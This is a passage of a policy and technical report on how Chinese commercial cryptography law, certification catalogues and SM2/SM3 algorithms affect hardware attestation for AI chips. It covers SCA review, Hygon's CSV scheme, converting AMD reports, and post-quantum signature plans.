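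There appears to be no public record of a foreign algorithm passing the review, or of the SCA refusing one. The service guide gives applicants a right to consult the SCA's approvals but does not provide for a public register. A government negotiating an agreement would have to ask the SCA directly.

Foreign industry opposed this kind of national approval before the Regulations took effect. DIGITALEUROPE's *comments to the Proposed Revision of Commercial Cryptography Administrative Regulation* asked the SCA to delete Article 9 of the 2020 draft. The trade association argued that experts around the world develop and test international cryptographic standards, and that World Trade Organization rules require China to base its own standards on relevant international ones. Article 9 of the final Regulations covers technical review.

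### Voluntary and compulsory certification

Certification applies to the finished product. Article 25 of the Law encourages companies to have their commercial cryptography tested and certified, but does not require it. When the first certification catalogue appeared in May 2020, Inside Privacy (2020) explained that the new certificate served only to assure customers that a product met Chinese encryption standards.

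Article 26 makes an exception for products that concern national security, people's livelihood or the public interest. These products go into a catalogue of critical network equipment and specialised cybersecurity products. Nobody may sell or provide them until a qualified body has certified them or found that they pass its tests.

China therefore has two catalogues with similar purposes. The compulsory catalogue under Article 26 restricts sales, while the certification catalogue lists the kinds of cryptographic product for which manufacturers can seek voluntary certification. A product can be in the certification catalogue without being in the compulsory one.

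#### The compulsory catalogue

The July 2023 version of the compulsory catalogue lists four kinds of network equipment and 34 kinds of security products. It includes firewalls, virtual private networks and secure operating systems, but no processors, security chips or trusted computing modules. Under this version, Article 26 does not stop a company from selling an uncertified GPU that can perform attestation.

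The entry for servers is also unlikely to apply. It covers rack servers with at least 256 gigabytes of memory and at least eight central processors, each with at least 14 cores. AI servers commonly have eight GPUs but only two central processors.

The catalogue lists public key infrastructure, which it describes as infrastructure that supports the management of public keys and provides authentication, encryption, integrity and non-repudiation. A system for issuing attestation certificates, if sold to a Chinese data centre, might therefore be a listed product even if the chip itself is not.

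Article 26 also requires certification of cryptographic services that use listed products. According to the legislature's gazette, some members found the draft unclear on whether the certifier had to examine the product, the service or the company. The final wording, settled on the day the Law passed, specifies the service. A Chinese company that uses a listed certificate system to verify attestation reports could therefore need certification for its service, even though the GPU that signs the reports does not need it.

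The 2023 certification rules require type testing for products in the compulsory catalogue, followed by supervision after certification. They use the mandatory standard GB 40050 for network equipment and GB 42250 for security products. Before the Law passed, DIGITALEUROPE (2019) complained that the draft seemed to require duplicate testing. The legislature responded to similar comments by applying the Cybersecurity Law's certification rules to Article 26 and instructing the authorities to avoid repeated tests.

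#### Fines for selling uncertified products

Article 36 punishes anyone who sells or provides a product or service covered by Article 26 without the required certification. The market regulator and the cryptography authorities order the seller or provider to correct or stop the violation, issue a warning, and confiscate the products and the unlawful income.

They may also impose a fine of one to three times the unlawful income if that income is at least 100,000 yuan. If the income is lower or there is none, the fine is 30,000 to 100,000 yuan. A company with 10 million yuan of unlawful income could thus lose the 10 million and pay up to 30 million more. For a supplier of data-centre equipment, this is a far greater deterrent than the fixed fines on operators.

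#### The duty on CII

Article 25 lets manufacturers choose whether to certify their products, but that choice is of limited use if they want to supply critical information infrastructure (CII), whose operators need certified products. A manufacturer could lawfully sell an uncertified attestation chip, but a CII operator could break the rules by using it.

Even specialists find this confusing. SESEC (2025), a European project that follows standardisation in China, first describes certification as mandatory in its account of the third catalogue, then explains that it is officially voluntary in current practice and that whether a product needs a certificate depends on what its users ask for. Banks and other financial organisations require certificates and carmakers increasingly do, but other sectors had not yet begun to when SESEC wrote.

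The second description fits Article 25 better, but SESEC wrote in the months before the 2025 CII Provisions took effect, so its account of lax demand in other sectors may be out of date for CII. In its November 2024 explanation of the draft Provisions, the SCA wrote that a few systems still used uncertified products or unreviewed techniques, which it called a considerable security risk.

### The certification catalogue

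The SCA and the market regulator have issued the certification catalogue in three batches. The first, issued in May 2020, covers 22 kinds of product. The second appeared in July 2022 and took effect immediately, as USITO's *SAMR and SCA released Commercial Cryptography Products Certification Catalogue (2nd Batch)* reported. SESEC counts six additions in that batch, including trusted modules, cloud cryptography and random number generators.

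The third batch, from 19 March 2025, added four more: a key management system for SM9 (a Chinese algorithm that derives public keys from users' identities), a cryptographic module for industrial controllers, and modules for two secure communication protocols, DTLCP and SSH. None of the four is an attestation device, though a verifier might use a protocol such as SSH to connect to a machine after checking its attestation report.

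The entries closest to attestation are in the first batch:

| Entry | Catalogue description | Main standards | Closest part of an attestation scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11. Signature verification server | Server that signs and verifies for applications, using digital certificates | GM/T 0029, GM/T 0028 | A verifier's server in China |
| 17. Trusted computing cryptographic support platform | Supports a computing platform's integrity, trustworthy identity and data security | GM/T 0011, 0012, 0058 and 0028 | A separate module that measures software and signs reports |
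| 18. Certificate authentication system | Issues, publishes, updates and revokes digital certificates | GM/T 0034 | The authority that certifies attestation keys |
| 20. Security chip | Integrated circuit with cryptographic algorithms and security functions that can manage keys | GM/T 0008 | A chip with a built-in attestation key |
| 22. Other cryptographic modules | Software, hardware, firmware or a combination that performs cryptographic operations and manages keys | GM/T 0028 | The security block and firmware inside a larger processor |

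Entry 17 nearly describes attestation, in which a verifier checks both that the software is intact and that the device is genuine. According to the catalogue, these products are mainly trusted cryptography modules and their service modules. This probably means components with a defined interface that other software can call, a narrower category than all chips that can sign a report.

#### The note on algorithms

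According to a note at the end of the first batch, the algorithms in certified products should meet the requirements of China's cryptography administration. The note lists seven industry standards as examples of these requirements. The standards cover the ZUC stream cipher, the SM4 block cipher, SM2 for signatures and key exchange, the SM3 hash function and SM9. Two of the seven deal with how to use SM2 and format its messages. In SESEC's translation, the third batch repeats the list with the words "including but not limited to".

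The note does not list ECDSA, RSA or SHA-384, so it offers no basis for certifying an American attestation chip as it stands. But the list is open-ended, so if ECDSA passed technical review, a manufacturer could argue that the algorithm met the SCA's requirements and that a certification body should accept it.

The product standards might still be an obstacle. GM/T 0034, the standard for certificate authentication systems, covers only systems that use SM2, so a foreign manufacturer could not satisfy it by running the same kind of certificate authority with RSA, even if the SCA accepted RSA.

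The note refers to the algorithms in the product, without distinguishing those the customer uses from those that are merely available. On a strict reading, an unused ECDSA function could therefore be a defect in a chip that supports both Chinese and foreign algorithms. A more lenient certification body could limit the certificate to the Chinese functions, but the operator would then have no certificate for the foreign signature that the attestation scheme needed.

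A second note requires tests of random number generation under GM/T 0005 and GM/T 0062. These tests matter for attestation because a device with a predictable random number generator could produce guessable keys, and an attacker can recover an ECDSA private key if the random value in a signature is predictable or repeated.

### How a product obtains a certificate

The certification rules for commercial cryptography products have three stages: type testing, an initial factory inspection and supervision after certification.

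The applicant first sends the certification body technical documents and evidence of its production capacity, quality control and security. The certification body draws up a test plan that specifies the laboratory, the number of samples and the standards to apply. The applicant supplies samples identical to the products it manufactures. If necessary, the certification body takes samples from the production line.

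Inspectors then visit the manufacturer to check whether it can make the product consistently and securely, using GM/T 0065 and GM/T 0066, two standards on the production of commercial cryptography. For a chip with a fused key, they would have good reason to inspect the place where the manufacturer creates or installs that key. Much of the world's advanced chip production is in Taiwan, where a visit by mainland Chinese inspectors would be politically awkward.

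The certification body considers the test and inspection results together. If it finds faults, it can give the applicant time to correct them before ending the application. Under the rules, each certification body sets its own time limits for the separate stages.

A certificate lasts five years, as long as the manufacturer keeps passing supervision. Inspectors can visit without notice and take samples from the factory or the market. The holder must apply for renewal during the last six months, and the certification body can then issue a new certificate based on its supervision alone.

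Firmware updates complicate the certification of attestation hardware. The rules normally treat each product model as a unit. If a unit has several versions, the applicant must explain the differences and may have to pay for further tests. A change to a certified product also requires an application, which the certification body may approve from the documents alone or only after tests. A chip maker with an urgent security update could therefore have to choose between leaving a known flaw in place and releasing firmware that the certificate does not yet cover.

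### Is a processor a cryptographic product?

AMD, Intel and NVIDIA build the attestation function into a much larger chip. It's not clear whether that makes the entire processor a commercial cryptography product.

The catalogue's wording gives some support for treating a processor that holds an attestation key as a security chip. The description of a security chip requires only an integrated circuit that contains cryptographic algorithms and security functions and manages keys, which such a processor is. Fu, Zhou and Tan define a commercial cryptography product as one that uses commercial cryptography for encryption or authentication, and include chips, boards and complete machines among its forms. They do not require cryptography to be the product's main function.

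But the same wording would cover the processors in most modern phones and laptops, which also store keys and check the signatures on their software. The catalogue's other entries are mainly specialised products, such as VPN gateways, payment keypads and bank cards. The standard for entry 20 sets cryptographic test criteria for security chips, and it would be odd to assess an entire GPU against it, since most of a GPU's circuits do arithmetic.

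DIGITALEUROPE's *comments to "Opinions on implementation of testing and certification of commercial cryptography"* (2020) asked the authorities to settle this by applying the core-function test to certification. The catalogue published two months later did not include such a rule.

A more practical solution is to treat the security block inside the processor as the product. Entry 22 covers combinations of hardware and firmware, so a manufacturer could seek a certificate for the part of the chip that stores the attestation key, measures software and signs reports. The certification body would have to examine the rest of the GPU only where it could interfere with that block. The catalogue does not rule this out, but it does not specify how to draw the boundary.

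If neither the processor nor its security block fell within the catalogue, the manufacturer could not obtain the certificate that a CII operator needed, because the certification rules apply only to catalogue products. The operator could argue that Article 9 of the Provisions does not require a certificate for something that is not a commercial cryptography product. Even if the SCA agreed, the algorithm would still need technical review, which is a separate requirement.

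### What does CII "use"?

The most important dispute about Article 9 of the 2025 CII Provisions is over what "used by critical information infrastructure" (关键信息基础设施使用的) covers. It could mean every cryptographic function in the facility, or only those that protect the facility. Attestation for a foreign inspectorate would be covered under the first reading but might not be under the second.

#### The case for every function

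Article 9 does not mention purpose. If a chip in a CII facility signs reports with ECDSA, the facility uses ECDSA in the ordinary sense of "use". Article 19 also penalises the use of uncertified products and unreviewed techniques regardless of purpose.

The Provisions' omission of the limiting condition found in Article 39 of the Regulations supports the same conclusion. The drafters had that wording available and might have left it out to avoid arguments about which facilities or functions needed protection.

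Regulators who wanted to control foreign cryptography would also have security reasons not to exempt attestation devices. A foreign chip with a hidden weakness could endanger a facility regardless of why the operator installed it. An attestation device is particularly sensitive because it has access to information about the server's software and sends signed messages to an outside party.

#### The case for protective functions only

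Other articles link the use of cryptography to protection. Articles 5 and 10 direct operators to use it to protect the facility and its data. The purpose of the Provisions, under Article 1, is to protect the security of CII, and Article 11 requires a plan for a "commercial cryptography safeguard system", based on the facility's needs. Article 9 could therefore simply set the quality of the cryptography used for this protection.

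The higher-ranking Law and 2023 Regulations likewise refer to systems that operators must protect with commercial cryptography. The SCA's assessment measures define "important networks and information systems" by this requirement. If the Provisions extended the duty to cryptography that protected nothing in the facility, they would go well beyond the rules they are meant to implement.

The broad reading also has consequences that the SCA is very unlikely to have intended. Servers, network cards, storage drives, phones and web browsers routinely use foreign algorithms to check software updates or open secure connections. An operator would need certification for every such product and technical review of all its algorithms, even for a staff member's phone if the phone counted as part of the facility.

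In its 2024 explanation, the SCA seems to have been thinking of products that operators had installed as safeguards. It mentioned only "a few" (个别) systems that still used uncertified products or unreviewed techniques. If every cryptographic function counted, the number would surely have been far larger, since ordinary computing equipment is full of foreign cryptography. The SCA also criticised operators for piling up cryptographic products without analysing their needs, which also suggests that it meant dedicated protective equipment.

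This evidence is indirect, however, because the SCA was explaining why new rules were necessary and did not try to define "use". It may also have counted only the problems its inspectors had found.

#### The deleted sentence on services

The November 2024 draft of Article 9 also required cryptographic services supplied to CII to meet standards at least as high as those of the facility they served. Under that rule, a chip maker's certificate or verification service would probably have had to meet the same requirements as a Chinese data centre that relied on it.

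The final text omits the sentence. Its removal makes it harder to extend a facility's duties to an outside provider's internal operations. But services that CII uses still need certification, so the change does not settle what "use" means. The drafters may have wanted a narrower rule, or may have thought the sentence unnecessary.

#### Which reading fits attestation?

For ordinary equipment, the narrow reading of Article 9 is more plausible, because the broad reading would put almost every facility in breach. The article's context and the way data centres work also support the narrow reading, although the text itself favours the broad one.

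An attestation scheme could not safely rely on this conclusion, because attestation authenticates a server and its software, and security authentication is one of the two functions in the Law's definition of cryptography. Attestation would count as protective on either reading if the operator also used the attestation reports to protect its own systems or to decide whether a machine could receive important data. The same would be true if the verifier used a key in the report to set up an encrypted connection for such data.

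The argument would be stronger for a scheme that signed reports only for an inspectorate, because the facility would be no less secure if the inspectorate stopped asking for them. But regulators might tolerate foreign algorithms in network cards and still object to a device that a foreign government relied on, so the operator would need written confirmation from the SCA before treating the narrow reading as permission.

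### Are Chinese algorithms compulsory?

In a June 2023 article presenting the lawyer Casper Sek's analysis, Mok left this question open and expected the regulators to issue clarifications.

Later rules partly settled the question. The 2025 CII Provisions extended the certification and technical review duties to CII in general, and the third batch of the certification catalogue again linked certification to Chinese standards. The SCA's inspection list then confirmed that inspectors would apply the technical review conditions.

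The requirement that CII operators use only SM algorithms arises from these instruments in combination, since none of them contains it as a general rule. An operator needs a certified product, and the catalogue ties certification to algorithms that meet the SCA's requirements. The named examples of such algorithms are all Chinese. An algorithm not on the list would have to pass a review that requires innovation.

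In practice, the rules come close to banning existing American attestation chips from CII. But the bodies that Fu, Zhou and Tan consulted said only that a product without Chinese algorithms might fail. This leaves the SCA some discretion, which it could use for an international agreement, though it gives manufacturers and data-centre operators no right to approval.

### Foreign manufacturers and certification

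ECIPE's *Regulation on Commercial Encryption* cites reports that, under the 1999 regime, foreign-owned companies could not in practice obtain the SCA's certification. It also says that in 2007 the SCA began to consider products such as the Trusted Platform Module, a security component that stores keys and can attest to a computer's software.

Article 21 of the Law provides for equal treatment, and the certification rules contain no condition on a manufacturer's nationality. But SESEC wrote in 2025 that the system still had many "indigenous requirements" and was difficult in practice for products from non-Chinese companies. SESEC gave no figures for applications or refusals, so it is hard to tell how often foreign applicants fail or how many decide not to apply.

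Both accounts can be true if the obstacle is now the product's design rather than the company's ownership. A foreign company may apply on equal terms, but it must redesign its product around Chinese algorithms and open its factory to inspectors. A Chinese competitor that built its product for the domestic market will usually have done much of this already. DIGITALEUROPE suggested reducing the burden by using the international standards ISO/IEC 19790 and ISO/IEC 15408 and accepting results from accredited foreign laboratories. The 2020 catalogue relied on Chinese industry standards instead.

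Japan, the European Union and others took up the complaint and challenged the Law at a World Trade Organization committee in November 2019, less than three weeks after China adopted it, according to 經貿法訊 (2021), a trade-law newsletter from National Chengchi University in Taiwan.

#### Protection of source code

Manufacturers also worry that certification will expose their designs. Article 31 forbids the cryptography authorities and other departments from requiring companies, or testing and certification bodies, to disclose source code or other proprietary information about cryptography. The legislature added this clause in October 2019, after some members asked for stronger duties of confidentiality.

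However, Article 31 restricts officials, while the testing and certification bodies have only a duty under Article 25 to keep trade secrets confidential. The certification rules require technical documents but don't specify whether these can include source code, so a manufacturer might have to disclose more to a laboratory than the SCA could require.

Technical review is harder to reconcile with Article 31, because the applicant must send working code to the SCA itself. The SCA could argue that the application is voluntary and that the reference code need not come from a commercial product. For ECDSA, an applicant could submit a public implementation and disclose nothing of value. A manufacturer's own key management mechanism would be more difficult, because the description and code might reveal how the manufacturer creates and protects the keys in all its chips, including those it sells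 outside China.

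## Attestation built on China's SM algorithms

A chip maker that wants to supply critical Chinese facilities could use the SM algorithms, which the certification catalogue already accepts, instead of seeking approval for ECDSA. An attestation report needs only SM2 for the signature and SM3 for the hashes. SM4 is a cipher, so it matters only if the verifier opens an encrypted connection to the machine.

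### How SM2 signs a message

*SM2 Digital Signature Algorithm* (Shen and Lee, 2014) describes the procedure in English. As in ECDSA, the private key is a number d and the public key is the point Q = dG, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. The multiples of G (G, 2G, 3G and so on) repeat after n steps, where n is a large prime. Calculations "mod n" keep only the remainder after division by n.

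To sign a message M, the device

1. computes Z = H(L ‖ ID ‖ a ‖ b ‖ G ‖ Q), where H is the hash function, ID is a text string identifying the signer, L is the length of that string, and a and b are the constants in the curve's equation
2. computes e = H(Z ‖ M)
3. picks a random number k between 1 and n − 1 and computes the point kG, whose first coordinate is x₁
4. computes r = e + x₁ mod n
5. computes s = (1 + d)⁻¹(k − rd) mod n.

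The signature is the pair (r, s). If r or s is zero, or r + k equals n, the device has to start again with a new k, but this is very rare.

The verifier has M, ID and Q, so it can compute Z and e. It checks that r and s are between 1 and n − 1, computes t = r + s mod n, and rejects the signature if t is zero. It then computes the point sG + tQ and adds its first coordinate to e. The signature is valid if the sum equals r mod n.

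This works because step 5 makes s(1 + d) equal to k − rd, so that

sG + tQ = (s + (r + s)d)G = (s(1 + d) + rd)G = kG.

The verifier therefore arrives at the point kG, and hence at x₁, without learning k or d.

#### Differences from ECDSA

ECDSA combines the same values differently. It sets r = x₁ mod n and s = k⁻¹(e + rd) mod n, and the verifier checks that the point s⁻¹(eG + rQ) has first coordinate r. An ECDSA signer has to invert a new k for every signature, whereas an SM2 signer inverts 1 + d, which is fixed for a given key, so a chip can compute the inverse once and store it.

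SM2 also hashes the signer's identity and public key along with the message, so a verifier that uses a different identity string from the signer's would reject a genuine report. Mismatched strings are a common source of errors when different companies' products have to work together. Yang (2021), in *ShangMi (SM) Cipher Suites for TLS 1.3*, specifies one string for opening a connection and another, "1234567812345678", for checking certificates, and warns that certificate authorities may choose others.

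As with ECDSA, a predictable or repeated k exposes the private key. Rearranging step 5 gives d = (k − s)/(r + s) mod n, so an attacker who knows k needs only one signature to compute d. Shen and Lee therefore require a random number generator approved by the Chinese cryptography authority. They also require an approved hash function, such as SM3.

### Key sizes and security level

SM2 keys and signatures are almost the same size as those of ECDSA on P-256, the curve Intel uses for its attestation quotes. AMD's attestation reports and NVIDIA's switch trays use the larger P-384 curve.

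| | SM2 with SM3 | ECDSA P-256 with SHA-256 | ECDSA P-384 with SHA-384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private key | 32 bytes | 32 bytes | 48 bytes |
| Public key (two coordinates) | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | 96 bytes |
| Signature | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | 96 bytes |
| Digest | 32 bytes | 32 bytes | 48 bytes |
| Approximate security level | 128 bits | 128 bits | 192 bits |

A security level of 128 bits means the best publicly known attack on an ordinary computer takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. For a well-chosen elliptic curve, that number is roughly the square root of n, and SM2's n is just under 2²⁵⁶.

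Switching to SM2 would therefore not reduce Intel's security on this measure, but it would reduce AMD's and NVIDIA's from 192 bits to 128. Yang explains that the Chinese standard allows only one curve, so they could not use a larger one to make up the difference.

The loss has little practical effect today, since 2¹²⁸ steps are far beyond any existing computer. But the larger curve, P-384, has more margin against future mathematical advances. If someone found an attack that needed only the square root of the current number of steps, breaking SM2 would take 2⁶⁴ steps, which a large computing cluster can manage, while breaking P-384 would take 2⁹⁶, which would still be out of reach.

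### Public analysis and the question of trust

China has published SM2, SM3 and SM4, so anyone can study them. Yang, who works for the Chinese payments company Ant Group, wrote in March 2021 that none of the three had any known weak keys or security issues.

In 2018 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also included SM2 signatures in ISO/IEC 14888-3, which also covers ECDSA, and SM3 in ISO/IEC 10118-3, which also covers SHA-256 and SHA-384. ISO had not finished standardizing SM4 when Yang wrote.

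ISO standardisation means that experts from many countries have had the chance to object to the algorithms, but it doesn't oblige a government or a laboratory to rely on them. The sec-certs database of product security certificates records a Dutch certification report that puts SM1, SM2, SM3 and SM4 "out of scope" because the certificate makes no security claims about them. A chip can therefore hold a respected European certificate that gives a verifier no assurance about its SM2 signatures.

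#### Who would gain from a hidden weakness

One objection to the SM algorithms is that China chose them and might know something about them that others do not. This matters especially for attestation, because China would also have the strongest motive to cheat. If Chinese cryptographers could compute SM2 private keys from public ones, China could forge reports from its own data centres, and a foreign verifier could not tell them from genuine ones. A second signature with a foreign algorithm would remove much of that advantage.

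There is no public evidence of such a weakness. The signing equations leave little room to hide one, so suspicion falls mainly on the curve. SM2's curve has the same form as P-256 and the same coefficient a = −3, but a different prime and b. Yang lists these constants without explaining how China chose them.

The American curves have a similar problem, because the US National Security Agency (NSA) generated their constants from seed values whose origin it has never explained. In 2014 NIST stopped recommending a random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, after leaked documents led cryptographers to conclude that the NSA had built a back door into it. China therefore has a comparable reason to distrust P-384, although forging reports from Chinese chips would be less useful to the United States than to China.

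A dishonest manufacturer could compromise attestation keys even if the algorithm were strong. It could build a chip that chose k, the number that should be random for each signature, by a secret pattern. Anyone who knew the pattern could then recover the attestation key from a single signature, and the signatures would look normal to everyone else. Replacing SM2 with ECDSA would not prevent this, so a verifier would have to examine the chip's random number generator under either algorithm.

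### SM support in attestation standards

International attestation standards already allow the SM algorithms but usually don't require them, so a product can comply with most of these standards without including SM2.

#### Security modules

The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, writes the specifications for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the most widely used separate security chip. The group's *TCG Algorithm Registry* (2023) gives SM2, its curve, SM3 and SM4 official identifiers, which lets software request them from a TPM in a standard way. It classes all four as "Assigned". ECDSA, P-256, P-384, SHA-256 and SHA-384 have the higher class "TCG Standard", meaning at least one of the group's specifications makes them mandatory. The group says that it does not analyse algorithms and that listing one is not an endorsement.

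SM2 support extends to the endorsement key, the long-term key that identifies the module and that a manufacturer certifies. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG EK Credential Profile for TPM Family 2.0* (2024) records that the profile has included a template for an SM2 endorsement key since 2018.

Products may still leave the algorithms out. *tpm2 add SM3 and SM4 support*, a change to a software TPM, adds both algorithms but leaves them off unless they are enabled when the software is built.

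China's counterpart to the TPM is the trusted cryptography module (TCM). Its main standard, GM/T 0011, builds on SM2, SM3 and SM4. A separate standard, GM/T 0012, defines the commands other software uses to access the module, and the certification catalogue requires compliance with both. A TPM that offered SM2 through the international commands might therefore satisfy the rules on algorithms and still fail certification as a TCM.

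#### Communication between components

Servers use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) to request certificates and then signed firmware measurements from the components inside them, including NVIDIA's recent GPUs. DMTF, an association of hardware and software companies, published version 1.4 of the protocol as *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025). ISO/IEC made the family of specifications an international standard in February 2026, under the title *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

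In SPDM, the server lists the algorithms it supports and the component selects from them. SANBlaze, a maker of test equipment, has a test procedure for SPDM 1.4 that offers SM2 and SM3 in the same message as ECDSA and the SHA family. An open-source SPDM library implements SM3, SM4, and SM2 signatures and key exchange.

A GPU maker could therefore add SM2 without inventing a new protocol. But a component can only negotiate an algorithm it supports, and NVIDIA lists no SM algorithm for its switch trays.

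#### Certificates and connections

X.509, the usual format for digital certificates, identifies the signature algorithm by a number, so certificates can use SM2 as easily as ECDSA. Zhang's *X.509*, an Alibaba engineer's change to Linux, lets the operating system read certificates signed with SM2 and SM3 under the Chinese standard GM/T 0015-2012. OpenSSL, the cryptographic library in much of the world's server software, can also compute SM2 signatures. It uses SM3 with them by default, according to OpenSSL's *EVP_SIGNATURE-SM2*.

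For connections, Yang's document adds the algorithms to TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures most web traffic. SM2 authenticates the server, SM3 does the hashing and SM4 encrypts the data. The two sides agree on a key using the ordinary TLS method on SM2's curve, not SM2's own key exchange protocol. The IETF, which writes the internet's technical standards, has not endorsed this use, and the official registry marks the new options as not recommended. They still work between two parties that both choose them, which would be enough for an inspectorate and a data centre.

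### Hygon's CSV, a working Chinese scheme

Hygon is a Chinese company whose first server processors used a design licensed from AMD. Its CSV feature isolates virtual machines from the host, as AMD's SEV does, and produces attestation reports using SM2 and SM3. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2025) described a deployed system that combines CSV's reports with those of a TPM.

Hygon has published the code for checking its attestation reports as *csv-rs 0.1.0* on docs.rs, a software documentation site. The code shows almost every step of the scheme. It also covers Hygon's DCU accelerators, which compete with GPUs for AI work.

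#### The certificate chain

Hygon's chain has four main keys:

- The Hygon Root Key certifies the Hygon Signing Key.
- The Hygon Signing Key certifies the Chip Endorsement Key, which belongs to a single chip.
- The Chip Endorsement Key certifies the Platform Endorsement Key.
- The Platform Endorsement Key signs the attestation report, which makes it the attestation key.

Hygon specifies SM2 signatures with SM3 for all four. The names and structure closely follow AMD's original SEV design, except that Hygon replaces AMD at the top.

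The library also defines an Owner Certificate Authority, a key for the organisation that owns the server. Hygon's certificate format has room for two signatures, so both the chip and the owner can certify a platform key. The checking code accepts a certificate if either signature matches the key under test. To confirm both signatures, a verifier must run the check twice, once with each signer's key.

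To check a chip, the library looks for the chip's certificate in a local folder. If the file is missing, the library sends the chip's serial number to Hygon's server and downloads the certificates for the signing key and the chip. Hygon supplies the root certificate with the library.

#### The signed report

In the original format, the signed part of a report contains

- a 64-byte field for the verifier's challenge
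- a 32-byte SM3 digest of the software with which the virtual machine started
- the machine's identifier and version, which its owner chooses
- the policy on what the host may do with it, for example whether debugging is allowed
- a digest of the public key used to set up a secure session, and a 16-byte nonce.

The signature is followed by the platform key's certificate, the chip's serial number and a checksum over both. The checksum is an SM3 code keyed with the nonce. Anyone holding the report can recover the nonce from it and recompute the checksum, so the checksum would not stop a forger. The SM2 signatures in the chain provide the protection. If an attacker substituted another chip's serial number, that chip's key would not match the certificate in the report.

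In a newer format, available since version 1.4 of the firmware interface, the signature covers more of the report, including the algorithm code and the firmware build. The format also adds registers that record events after the machine has started. In *Hygon*, a July request on a Chinese Linux project's bug tracker, wojiaohanliyang (2025) explained that these registers let customers track important events and check that the machine is behaving as expected. The registers would be useful for an AI agreement because an operator could start approved software and load something else later.

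Hygon's scheme shows that attestation built on SM algorithms is technically feasible for processors. A foreign verifier could check the attestations with freely available software, since the library is open source and relies on OpenSSL. However, the verifier would have to trust a root key held by a Chinese company.

### Converting an AMD report to SM2 and SM3

An AMD SEV-SNP report shows what a Western manufacturer would have to change. The chip signs the report's first 672 bytes, which include a 64-byte field for the nonce, a 48-byte launch measurement and the chip's identity.

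The nonce field and most of the others could stay as they are. The conversion would go as follows:

1. AMD assigns a new code for "SM2 with SM3" in the field that names the signature algorithm, where its specification now allows only one value.
2. At launch, the firmware computes the running digest with SM3, mᵢ = SM3(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ dᵢ). The result takes up 32 bytes of the 48-byte field, and zeros fill the rest. The same applies to two other fields, which hold digests of keys from the virtual machine's owner.
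3. The chip computes Z for its SM2 key. With the identity string "1234567812345678", the input to the hash is 210 bytes: 2 for the length, 16 for the string, and 32 for each of the six numbers that describe the curve, G and Q. The chip can store the result.
4. It computes e = SM3(Z ‖ M) over 32 + 672 = 704 bytes, then r and s as above.
5. It writes r and s into the signature field, which reserves 72 bytes for each. Each needs only 32.
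6. AMD issues SM2 certificates for the chip's key and for the intermediate and root keys above it. Each 512-byte RSA signature in the chain becomes a 64-byte SM2 signature.

The verifier must also recompute the expected measurement from the approved software itself, because a SHA-384 digest cannot be converted into an SM3 digest. An inspectorate that had kept only a list of approved digests would have to obtain the programs again.

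#### Firmware, silicon and keys

AMD could make some of these changes with a firmware update. Others depend on circuits and keys that it cannot alter after manufacture.

| Change | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Algorithm code and report layout | Firmware |
| SM3 measurements | Firmware, but slower if the chip has no SM3 circuit |
| SM2 signatures | Firmware if the security processor can do general 256-bit arithmetic; new silicon if signing is possible only in a circuit built for the American curves |
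| Attestation key | Firmware if it can derive an SM2 key from a secret already in the chip; otherwise a new key installed at manufacture |
| Random numbers | No change if the existing generator passes the Chinese tests; otherwise probably new silicon |
| Certificates | New root and intermediate keys at the manufacturer, but no change to the chip's circuits |
| Signature check on the firmware itself | New silicon if the checking code is in read-only memory |

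The attestation key is the most favourable item for AMD. The current key depends on both the chip and the firmware version, which suggests that the chip derives it from a permanent secret. New firmware could derive an SM2 key from the same secret by a separate calculation. AMD would then need the matching public key to issue a certificate. It already generates chip certificates on request, so it may be able to compute the new public keys without handling the chips again.

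NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs would be harder to convert because their signing key is fused into the chip and hidden from firmware. If the circuit that uses the key can only produce ECDSA signatures, no update will make it produce SM2 signatures. The fused key could instead certify a new SM2 key created by firmware, much as a key rooted in Intel's hardware certifies a locally derived attestation key. The attestation report would then carry an SM2 signature, but the certificate chain above it would still depend on ECDSA, and the SCA might refuse to accept that.

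The problem in the last row of the table applies to every manufacturer. Permanent code in a chip usually checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware before the firmware runs, typically with RSA or ECDSA. This would not matter if the SCA reviewed only the attestation report. If it reviewed everything the report's security depends on, the manufacturer would need a new chip, because a firmware update cannot change the permanent code.

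For a trial or a lightly regulated facility, a manufacturer could probably produce an attestation report signed with SM2 on some existing hardware at modest cost. A product for critical infrastructure would more likely be a new chip for the Chinese market, with SM circuits, a tested random number generator and its own certificate chain. Hygon took this route, starting from an AMD design.

### The move to post-quantum signatures

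A chip designed today for SM2 may not remain acceptable for long, because SM2 is as vulnerable to quantum computers as ECDSA. Both countries are preparing replacements, and they may choose different ones.

#### American standards in attestation hardware

The United States is further ahead on post-quantum signatures. NIST's two 2024 signature standards, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, are already entering attestation specifications. The Trusted Computing Group has added ML-DSA to the TPM. This required new commands because the algorithm signs a whole message instead of a short digest. Help Net Security's *New TCG guidance gives buyers a way to test PQC-ready TPM claims* describes the minimum profile that a TPM must now meet to count as ready for post-quantum cryptography. SPDM 1.4 can also negotiate post-quantum signatures.

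The smallest version of ML-DSA produces 2,420-byte signatures, compared with 64 bytes for SM2. They would not fit in AMD's 512-byte signature field. Hygon pads its report to 4,096 bytes, but the original format leaves only about 1,550 of them unused, so an ML-DSA signature would not fit there either, even without counting the larger certificates. Both companies would need new report formats to use ML-DSA.

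#### China's preparations

China has begun to look for its own algorithms. In February 2025 its Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards invited cryptographers around the world to propose new public-key algorithms, hash functions and block ciphers. In August 2026 Shanghai Jiao Tong University and a consortium of state-owned companies led by China Telecom launched PQMagic, an open-source project to develop post-quantum algorithms for banking, energy and telecommunications.

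*China Counterattacks Western Quantum Threats With New Open-Source Cryptography Engine* (2026), a news report on the launch of PQMagic, presents it as a response to NIST's finished standards but does not mention a finished Chinese standard. PQMagic is software, and its launch did not give any algorithm the SCA's approval. A chip maker therefore could not use it as a specification for future Chinese attestation hardware.

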